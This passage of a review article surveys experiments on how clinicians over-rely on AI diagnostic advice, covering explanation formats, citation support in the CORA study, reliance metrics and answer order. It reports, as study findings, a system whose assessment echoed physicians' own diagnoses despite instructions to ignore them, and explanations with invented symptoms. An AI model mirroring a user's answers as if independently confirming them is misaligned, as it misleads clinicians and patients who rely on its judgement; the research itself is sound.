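Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with a chain of thought as with a bare diagnosis. The two formats differed mainly in the second row, where GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis with a faulty explanation. Radiologists shown a chain of thought accepted 94.0% of those diagnoses, which raised their accuracy but doesn't suggest that they were checking the reasoning closely. This result is consistent with Lack and colleagues' warning that the mere presence of an explanation can create trust, whatever it contains.

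The differential did much worse when its first diagnosis was wrong. In three of those seven cases, the right diagnosis was second on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete and discourage people from considering anything else. That would explain why radiologists missed diagnoses that were not on the list. It would not explain why they preferred the first diagnosis to a correct second one, but they may have trusted the list's order.

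Some of the matches may not be due to GPT-4, since a radiologist can make the same mistake independently. The wrong cases also differed between formats, with seven for the differential, five for the bare diagnosis and four for the chain of thought. Comparing the match rates with how often the group without AI made the same mistakes would show how much of the difference the format caused. As it stands, the experiment gives a reason to be careful with ranked lists, but little evidence that a chain of thought helps radiologists detect errors.

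### Adding text to the same advice

Three other experiments varied only the explanation that came with the advice. In each, text explanations made people more likely to agree with the advice.

*Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023) reports the smallest experiment. Three Russian-speaking doctors with 9 to 40 years of experience read patients' complaints along with the diagnosis from the medical record, and judged whether the diagnosis was a valid hypothesis. In the first round, each diagnosis came with an explanation by GPT-3.5. In the second, the doctors judged mostly the same diagnoses without explanations.

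| | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Doctor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the explanation present | 426 | 397 | 455 |
| Agreed without it | 399 | 378 | 414 |
| Agreed only with the explanation | 38 | 39 | 48 |
| Agreed only without it | 11 | 17 | 7 |

This is an increase of four to nine percentage points across about 475 diagnoses. Some of the increase could come from the order, because every doctor saw the explanations first and may have become stricter later. The study also can't show whether the doctors were wrong to agree more often, since most of the recorded diagnoses were presumably right. But the researchers asked GPT-3.5 only to explain why the complaints fitted the diagnosis, which produces one-sided explanations. Where all three doctors accepted the diagnosis, at least one found an error in 30% of the explanations, and at least two did in 5%.

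*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested right and wrong AI advice separately. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They answered once with an AI's prediction and once without it. The AI was right on ten of the 12. Each person saw the prediction in one of four formats: with a confidence score, a heat map, similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V.

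| Format | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Change overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Text explanations raised accuracy the most when the AI was right and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. They had the best overall result because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If the AI had been right on fewer than about 58% of the photographs, text explanations would have lowered overall accuracy.

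The explanations rarely invented features of the skin. More often, they applied the criteria for melanoma to unclear features. In one case the AI misclassified a mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation cited the mole's mismatched halves as support. This was a plausible reading of an unusual but harmless mole, and a person without training could not easily reject it. The researchers note that their prompt may have made GPT-4V sound more confident.

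### Whether medical training protects against persuasive text

Xu and colleagues ran a second experiment with 153 primary care physicians and concluded that medical expertise protects against wrong advice. The physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease in each of 12 photographs. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Its prediction raised the accuracy of the physicians' first diagnosis by 25.8 points when shown alone and by 17.7 points when shown with a written explanation. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone, but this difference could be due to chance.

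When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed in any format. This may reflect the difficulty of the task more than their resistance to bad advice. Without AI, only 11.5% of their first diagnoses were right, so there were few right answers that wrong advice could change. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without becoming less accurate. Counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnoses would be a better test of their resistance.

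The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students and found that more of them were "deferential", meaning they were right only on photographs where the AI was right. But someone who knows little about skin disease could fit this definition without ever following the AI, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate deference from lack of knowledge.

Encouragingly, physicians' confidence also matched their accuracy better with written explanations, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the explanations, because it also reflects the effect of having AI, but the correlation also held up better with text than with the other formats when the AI was wrong. However, when physicians saw the AI's answer before giving their own, the share of deferential physicians rose most in the text group, by 19 percentage points.

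Other experiments suggest that medical training protects only partly against overreliance. In the study by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations increased even experienced doctors' agreement with the model. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, found overreliance among 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists.

Each participant assessed 80 X-rays. An AI suggested one finding per X-ray, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 X-rays in each of four conditions: no explanation, a heat map, a short text, and both the heat map and the text. They believed they were using four different AI systems, but the same model made all the predictions.

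Across all 80 X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. When the AI was wrong, however, participants with text alone were 6.2 points less accurate than those with a heat map and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. They were 10.1% more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion if the text with it was relatively accurate than if they had no explanation. Such a text can correctly describe a shadow on the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease.

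### When an explanation could reveal the error

Explanations help most when their quality matches that of the advice. Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists rate how much of each explanation was factually correct, and called an explanation "insightful" if it was good and the suggestion was right, or if it was poor and the suggestion was wrong. When explanations were insightful, participants who saw both text and a heat map were 6.3 points more accurate than participants who saw no explanation. When explanations were not insightful, participants who saw both were 3.9 points less accurate than those who saw no explanation, although this difference could be due to chance.

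Text and heat maps together may have worked because people could compare them and notice conflicts, such as when the text places a shadow in the left lung but the heat map highlights the right one. But a hospital can't show only insightful explanations, because it would have to know beforehand which suggestions are right. A capable language model could also make the problem worse if it writes equally convincing text for right and wrong answers.

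Explanations may not help even when they clearly show that a model is using the wrong evidence. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at hospitals in 13 US states. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. They assessed two cases without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw image explanations.

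*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 points higher with the standard model and its explanations than without AI. That figure includes the effect of the predictions, so it does not measure the effect of the explanations alone. With the biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the harm.

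The explanations contained the information that clinicians needed to spot the model's mistake. Some highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* points out is irrelevant to the cause of breathing failure. Clinicians still followed the model's predictions, which suggests that more faithful explanations may not be enough to prevent overreliance. The clinicians may not have noticed the highlighted bone, or may not have known how to interpret it. A written statement that the diagnosis was based on bone density might have been harder to miss, but this experiment did not test one.

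### How the designs differ

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from their designs.

| Study | Participants | Formats each person saw | Share of advice that was right | Same advice in every format? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists | One | 65–80% | No |
| Umerenkov and colleagues | 3 doctors | Both, with explanations first | Not measured | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues, first experiment | 623 lay people | One | 83% | Yes |
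| Xu and colleagues, second experiment | 153 primary care physicians | One | About 79% | Yes |
| Kayser and colleagues | 85 doctors and students | All four, in random order | 70% | Yes |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | One | Half of the predictions came from a biased model | Yes |

When each person sees only one format, differences in skill between the groups can look like an effect of the format. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is a particular concern in their study because the groups had only 23 to 30 radiologists. Showing every format to each person largely cancels out differences in individual skill, but what people learn from one format can influence how they use the next. Kayser and colleagues tried to limit this influence with a random order, breaks and the story about four AI systems.

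Keeping the advice the same isolates the effect of the explanation, but it makes the explanation less like one from a current chatbot. In the dermatology study, GPT-4V explained predictions that a separate image model had made. In the chest X-ray study, a smaller model trained on sentences from radiology reports wrote the text. Neither explanation was a chain of thought that could have improved the diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues tested the output as a doctor would receive it, which is closer to practice but makes it harder to say why one format did better.

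None of these experiments measured what happened to patients. Participants judged written cases or images and could not examine the patient or order another test. They also saw far more wrong advice than the best current models would give on similar exam questions. If the advice were wrong less often, text that makes clinicians more likely to agree with it would do better on average, but clinicians might also become less alert to the remaining errors.

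### Ratings of trust compared with decisions

Clinicians tend to rate explanations favorably. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports an experiment in which 116 clinicians were more confident in their own diagnoses and trusted the system more when it gave written and visual explanations than when it gave only a diagnosis. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* describes a similar result for sepsis treatment, where clinicians rated an AI's recommendations as more useful when it also showed which patient features had influenced them.

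The chest X-ray study compared such ratings with actual decisions. Participants ranked the four conditions by preference, and text alone had the best average rank while the heat map had the worst. They also thought the system with heat maps was on average 17% less accurate than the system with text, although the two were equally accurate by design. Yet text led to the most errors when the AI was wrong. Reading it also raised the average decision time from 36.0 to 42.8 seconds, with no overall gain in accuracy.

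In the radiology experiment, the radiologists rated all three formats about equally helpful, but those shown a differential diagnosis followed wrong diagnoses more than twice as often as those shown a bare diagnosis or a chain of thought. A hospital that chose a format by asking its radiologists which was most helpful would probably miss this difference.

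## What clinicians do when the explained advice is wrong

A hospital that tracks only the average accuracy of its clinicians' decisions can miss a problem. An explanation that makes clinicians more willing to follow a good model can raise that average while also leading them to give up more of their own right answers when the model is wrong.

Suppose that doctors answer 1,000 questions alone and then see a model's advice. On 200 of the questions only the model is right, and on 50 only the doctor is right. On the rest, both are right or both are wrong. These invented results compare the same advice with and without an explanation:

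| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' wrong answers corrected, out of 200 | 120 | 150 |
| Doctors' right answers lost, out of 50 | 20 | 35 |
| Net gain in right answers | 100 | 115 |

The explanation raises average accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, but doctors also abandon more right answers, 35 instead of 20. Chanda and colleagues consider this the more dangerous kind of error. Hospitals rely on clinicians to catch a model's mistakes, and in these 35 cases the clinician already had the right answer.

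### Two rates of reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed measuring the two effects separately:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of answers corrected, among cases where the clinician was wrong at first and the model was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of answers kept, among cases where the clinician was right at first and the model was wrong.

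On the potassium question, a doctor who chose furosemide and switches to the model's correct answer, spironolactone, counts toward the rate of AI reliance. A doctor who chose spironolactone and keeps it when the model wrongly answers hydrochlorothiazide counts toward the rate of self-reliance. Ideally, both rates would be 100%. Someone who accepts all advice scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and someone who ignores all advice scores the reverse. In the invented example, the explanation raises AI reliance from 60% to 75% and lowers self-reliance from 60% to 30%.

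If A is the share of all decisions where only the model is right, and B the share where only the clinician is right, the advice changes average accuracy by

A × (AI reliance) − B × (1 − self-reliance)

As models improve, there are fewer cases in which the clinician is initially right and the model's advice is wrong. If these cases make up only 1% of decisions, clinicians could follow the wrong advice in all of them and average accuracy would fall by just one percentage point. Average accuracy therefore becomes a weaker measure of how clinicians handle wrong advice.

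Researchers can calculate these rates only if clinicians answer before seeing the advice, and the rates leave out cases where the clinician's first answer and the advice are both right or both wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, notes that there has been little research on whether they are valid across different fields.

### Citations and wrong answers in the CORA study

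Chanda and colleagues applied the two rates to CORA, their dermatology assistant, which cites passages it retrieves from guidelines and a textbook. For this experiment, CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open Meta model that a clinic could run on its own computers.

The 46 physicians came from 21 countries and each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. Before they could revise an answer, they marked whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer. Software highlighted the relevant sentences in each passage. The researchers hid the names of the sources so that a famous textbook would not sway the ratings, and did not tell the physicians that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

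Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%; 37 physicians improved and one got worse. When using CORA, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. CORA had given a wrong answer in 17 of those 23 cases. Neither rate includes the other six. Judging from the counts, CORA had agreed with the physician's right answer in those cases, so they may have been slips.

The overall rates, 64.3% for AI reliance and 64.6% for self-reliance, look balanced, but both depended heavily on whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer:

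| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Only CORA right: physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Only the physician right: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they saw support for a wrong answer, compared with two of 25 when they saw none.

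Physicians were right to treat perceived support as a sign of quality, but they relied on it too much. In the disagreements in the table, CORA was right 84% of the time when a physician saw support and 67% when the physician saw none. Yet physicians followed CORA about 75% of the time when they saw support and 25% when they didn't. They too often accepted wrong answers that seemed supported and rejected answers that seemed unsupported, even though the latter were right twice as often as their own.

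The physicians also judged that the cited passages supported 48% of CORA's wrong answers in these disagreements, compared with 71% of its right ones. Chanda and colleagues suggest that many passages dealt with the right disease or drug but lacked the specific fact needed to settle the question. Such a passage can make an answer look verified, and they argue that it may be more dangerous than no citation.

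The counts behind this finding are small. The 95% confidence interval for self-reliance is 17% to 53% with perceived support and 79% to 100% without it, so the difference is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain. The researchers also did not assign perceived support at random, so the difference may reflect physicians' doubt about their own answers, which could have made them quicker both to see support in a passage and to switch. Since every physician saw citations, the study cannot show whether they would have resisted CORA's wrong answers better without citations. Some of the overall gain may have come from looking at each question twice.

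*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar trade-off in an experiment on other kinds of explanation. Explanations that included examples produced higher AI reliance than explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but self-reliance was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation. These results are also imprecise, but they come from comparing groups that saw different explanations, so they don't depend on participants' own ratings of support.

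### Flawed advice for physicians trained in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with conventional resources. Half received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers deliberately added errors to three of the six recommendations. Three physicians who did not know which group each response came from then scored it on its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps it proposed.

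The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

These averages include the three cases without errors. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, it was about 28 points per case. Consulting ChatGPT was also optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group did so. The effect on those who read a flawed recommendation may therefore have been even larger.

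The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so the 14 points combine the harm of bad advice with the loss of the help that good advice would have given. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, an older study, gives some idea of the harm alone. It measured how well 50 general practitioners assessed skin lesions before and after they received advice from a fictitious AI. When the AI was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 points and correct treatment plans by 29. The doctors' confidence in their decisions rose by 5.7 points.

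Everyone in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had completed 20 hours of training, and wrong advice still did plenty of damage. Without an untrained group for comparison, the trial cannot show whether the training reduced that damage.

### When the right diagnosis is missing from the list

Reading a model's reasoning could help a physician notice that its suggestions are wrong. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested this with 28 physicians at one Chinese hospital, from doctors just out of residency to consultant haematologists. Each diagnosed five real cases of rare blood diseases three times, first from the admission record, then after seeing ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1, and finally after reading o1's analysis and chain of thought.

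Physicians' diagnoses improved significantly after they saw the list, and the reasoning added no significant further gain. The improvement came from recently trained doctors and specialists outside haematology. With the list, their scores no longer differed significantly from those of the haematologists, who had done well without it.

The researchers called a list of diagnoses biased if it did not include the right one. The odds that a physician's diagnosis failed to improve were 46 times as high after a biased list as after a list that included the right diagnosis. After the physicians had also read the chain of thought, the odds were 54 times as high, so reading it did not solve the problem. Both estimates are extremely rough, and the confidence interval for the first runs from 6 to 5,868.

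These ratios are weak evidence of how often physicians were misled. A list that omits the right diagnosis can hardly help anyone find it, so the ratio would likely be large even if every physician ignored the list. The measure also groups physicians whose performance stayed the same with those who got worse. Biased output clearly removed the benefit of using the model, but whether it did further harm is less certain.

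Physicians rated the biased responses as less useful, but they did so after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that anyone recognised a bad list beforehand.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the advice

A clinician may discover that advice was wrong when patients do not respond as predicted. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians learn from such evidence. They analysed the decisions of 223 physicians recruited online, 105 in one experiment and 118 in another.

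Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were false, since the drug was no more effective in one group than in the other. The physician decided whether to give the drug to each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

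| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| Received the drug: "high sensitivity" | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| Received the drug: "low sensitivity" | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Rated effectiveness: "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness: "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

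In the first experiment, physicians' response to the false label made it look partly correct. They gave the drug to more of the "high sensitivity" patients, so about 65% of those patients would have recovered, compared with about 48% of the others. A physician who looked only at recoveries would have concluded that the AI was right. To discover the error, the physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group.

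That cannot explain the second experiment, where 70% of patients recovered whatever the physician did. Physicians left an average of 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, and about 13 of them would have recovered without the drug. This was strong evidence that the drug did nothing, yet physicians still rated its effectiveness at 47 in that group and 68 in the other. People often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover on their own, so the AI did not cause the whole overestimate. Only the difference of about 20 points between the groups reflects the labels.

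Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI was experimental or well tested. In ordinary practice, doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. But this defence applies better to the decision to treat than to the final ratings, in which the physicians were asked to judge what the drug had done over 60 patients.

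### Which studies isolate the explanation

Physicians can rely too much on wrong advice even when it comes without an explanation, as they did with the labels in the study by Vinas and colleagues. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compares advice with and without an explanation. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% of the time with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by two to four percentage points, apparently by making people somewhat more likely to follow any advice, since the effect did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice.

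| Study | What the comparison varies | Does it isolate the explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | Whether physicians judged a citation supportive | No, everyone saw citations |
| Qazi and colleagues | Error-free or flawed advice | No |
| *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* | List of diagnoses, then the same list with reasoning | Partly, but everyone saw the reasoning last |
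| Vinas and colleagues | Two false labels | No, there was no explanation |
| *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* | Style of explanation, or none | Yes |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Advice with or without an explanation | Yes |

The dermatology and chest X-ray experiments in the previous section also isolate the effect of the explanation, and in both, text explanations made wrong advice more harmful. There is stronger evidence that clinicians follow wrong advice than that explanations make them follow it more often. The effect of an explanation seems to depend on its form and on what the reader knows.

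### Why clinicians follow wrong advice

One proposed cause is that readers mistake fluent writing for good reasoning. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier research found that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic. Lack and colleagues compare this to how people often believe witnesses because they sound confident, even when their accounts contain contradictions.

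There is little direct evidence on whether fluent text increases automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls the idea plausible but found no study that tested it directly. The trial by Qazi and colleagues did not compare fluent advice with clumsy advice. In the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often whether GPT-4 had written about 60 words or almost 190, so the amount of polished text cannot fully explain why they followed them.

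Advice may also narrow attention. *Black Box Warning* quotes aviation research suggesting that people with automated cues make less effort to look for other information. Spitzer and colleagues cite psychological studies of fault trees to explain why radiologists did badly with a list of five diagnoses. Fault trees are branching diagrams of the possible causes of a failure, and the more causes a diagram lists, the less people think about those it leaves out.

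The study by Umerenkov and colleagues shows that readers can overlook errors in an explanation even after noticing that something is wrong. One of the study's authors, who had medical training, re-examined 40 explanations that at least two of the three doctors had marked as faulty and counted 24 invented symptoms. The doctors' comments had mentioned only 12. The doctors needed no outside knowledge to spot an invented symptom, because the patient's complaints were on the same page. They may have stopped once they had found one fault.

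A third explanation is deference, in which clinicians follow the model because they think it knows more than they do. Lack and colleagues warn that step-by-step text encourages deference, and argue that this effect probably depends on whether people also regard the model as an authority. Chanda and colleagues cite a study of non-experts in which citations increased trust in an answer even when the researchers had chosen them at random. That result fits deference better than careful checking.

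Questionnaire evidence is mixed on whether people's stated attitudes to AI predict how they act. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they trusted an AI more also followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.43). Reported trust tended to be higher among people who used the AI's explanations more and lower among those who used the underlying evidence more. But in the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, neither physicians' attitudes to AI nor their views of the labels' reliability predicted how they treated patients. Stated attitudes may not capture a habit of following the system.

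Deference can also be sensible. A physician who knew that CORA was right in 78% of the disagreements, but had no way to check its advice, would do best to switch every time. Low self-reliance is partly a result of following a generally better adviser. Bokov and colleagues describe a 2026 trial in which doctors improved with AI help, whether they used it before or after forming an opinion, but doctors working with the AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

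The last proposed cause is the effort of checking. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more when an answer is harder to verify. Many people don't check even when checking is easy. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click on a link to its sources.

CORA made checking easy by showing the passages, highlighting the relevant sentences and requiring physicians to rate each passage, but the physicians still accepted many wrong answers. A reader who has the passage must still know enough to notice what it fails to establish, and a physician who consults an assistant because a question is difficult may not know enough. Black Box Warning also describes a study of computer readings of heart tracings, in which clinicians accepted a false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation,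 an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

### How much experience protects

If clinicians need knowledge to check advice, experienced clinicians should resist wrong advice better. The clearest evidence comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

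| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong in more than half of those cases. The suggestions came without explanations, so this is again a test of wrong advice in general. The run of correct suggestions at the start may have made the radiologists less careful, although *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes research in which the order of right and wrong suggestions did not affect how readily physicians accepted later ones.

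Other studies provide less evidence about the effect of experience. The physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues had worked for an average of 11 to 13 years and still followed the false labels, but the disease was invented, so their knowledge could not help them. In the CORA study, accuracy improved at every level of experience, and the 48 decisions that show self-reliance are too few to split by experience.

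The mammography results also do not show why experience helped. Very experienced radiologists may be better at resisting a wrong suggestion, or they may more often have the right answer in mind before seeing the suggestion. Relative self-reliance would distinguish these explanations because it counts only cases where the clinician started out right. To calculate it, however, the radiologists would have had to rate each mammogram before seeing the suggestion.

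## Ways of presenting answers so that trust matches reliability

Clinicians often follow wrong advice even when they could find the error on the page. Researchers have therefore tried changing what people see alongside a model's advice, and when they see it, so that people's trust in the model matches its reliability. Some of these changes have improved decisions in experiments, but mostly among students or on written cases.

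### Probabilities or written explanations

A screen can show the model's confidence in each answer, or it can give reasons for one answer. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared these formats in experiments with university students. One hundred students worked on visual puzzles that involved finding the missing panel of a pattern, and 80 worked on logic questions from the US law school admission test. Each student worked through ten hard problems in one format, and the AI's advice was right on six.

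| Task and format | Right advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Puzzles, model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Law test, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law test, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Law test, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Law test, model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

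On the puzzles, the differences between formats could be due to chance. On the law test, the model's explanations clearly did best. They were the only format that raised students' scores above 60%, the score they would have got by accepting every answer.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that the best format depends on the task. They suggest that a written explanation is easier to use when the problem is also in words. The probabilities were also little help in spotting errors on the law test, because GPT-5, which supplied the advice, often assigned very high probabilities to its wrong answers. But the two experiments used different models as well as different tasks, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

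The law test result contrasts with the dermatology and chest X-ray experiments, in which written explanations made wrong advice more harmful. This may be because a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument, while checking a medical explanation often requires prior knowledge. No experiment has compared the two directly.

Even with the best format, students corrected only 47.5% of the model's wrong advice and followed 89.2% of its right advice. The advice was also much less accurate than a current model's answers to medical exam questions. If these rates stayed the same, students would do better by accepting every answer once the model was right more than about 81% of the time.

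In a smaller experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the answer but rose after the explanation.

### The model's record on similar cases

Telling clinicians that a model is right 90% of the time can't help them decide which answers to doubt, because that figure is the same for every patient.

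*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) discusses a controlled study in which 272 participants saw an AI's performance described in one of five ways. Stating its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions. Showing its performance on similar earlier cases did improve them, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. Agreement between samples gives no warning in that situation, so a record of similar cases could help provide one. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) describes a closely related experiment, possibly the same one, in which participants made 40 predictions about individuals with an AI that was right 80% of the time. The benefit may differ for clinicians and patients.

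To build such a record, a hospital could store each of the model's answers with the patient's eventual diagnosis. For a new patient, software would find similar past patients and report how often the model had been right. A broad definition of "similar" would bring the figure close to the model's overall accuracy, while a narrow one would leave few cases. If the model was right for 12 of 20 similar patients, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be between 39% and 78%. Rare diseases would have the shortest records, and the hospital would have to start a new record whenever it changed models.

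### Disagreement and evidence against the answer

A vote count shows the clinician that the model also gave other answers. No published experiment seems to have shown clinicians a vote among samples. In the closest test, by Cohen and colleagues, showing probabilities had no clear advantage over showing only an answer.

The minority answer is still worth showing because it may be right. Bokov and colleagues cite research in which pressure on models to reach a consensus suppressed a correct minority answer. But a list of alternatives alone may not help, since radiologists shown a ranked list often followed its first diagnosis when it was wrong. Clinicians also need the evidence that distinguishes the alternatives.

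Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested a system that displays such evidence. They prompted a version of GPT-4 to produce a table of possible diagnoses. The table shows whether the clinician, the AI or both suggested each diagnosis, with a short critique of the evidence for and against it. The clinician can then discuss the case with the system.

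The critiques depend on the same fallible model. In one case, the system reported a fever in a patient whose recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C). A participant noticed, and the system corrected itself. In 10% of the cases where clinicians answered first, the system left out the comparison.

### Whether the clinician or the AI should answer first

Asking clinicians to commit to an answer before they see the AI's should protect their independent judgement. Everett and colleagues compared this order with the reverse in a trial with 70 US physicians, who worked through up to six written cases in an hour. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered using conventional resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI system and could revise their answers. Other physicians scored the answers without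 knowing which group they came from.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. On final diagnoses and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

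This does not show that AI-first is safer. The AI scored well on its own, so an order that made physicians copy more of its answers would have raised their scores. The researchers did not plant errors in the advice, so the trial can't show which order better protects physicians from wrong answers. After physicians in the AI-second group consulted the AI, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12. The 75% baseline comes from that group's first answers, so part of the group's gain may have come from a second look at each case.

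In the AI-second order, the physician's answers also seem to have influenced the system's own assessment, even though the researchers had told it to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the system's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of AI-second cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases. A physician could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

### How a clinician's opinion steers the model

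*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) studied this influence in simulations. The researchers gave 61 published hospital cases to 21 versions of eight models, running each case 20 times. The model saw the case alone, with notes from an expert, or with notes from a clinician who had missed the diagnosis. They always told the model to do its own analysis.

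Expert notes raised the rate at which the models included the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of this gain came from models copying the diagnosis from the notes. Misleading notes lowered the rate by an average of 5.4 points, with losses ranging from almost none for Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points for GPT-4o.

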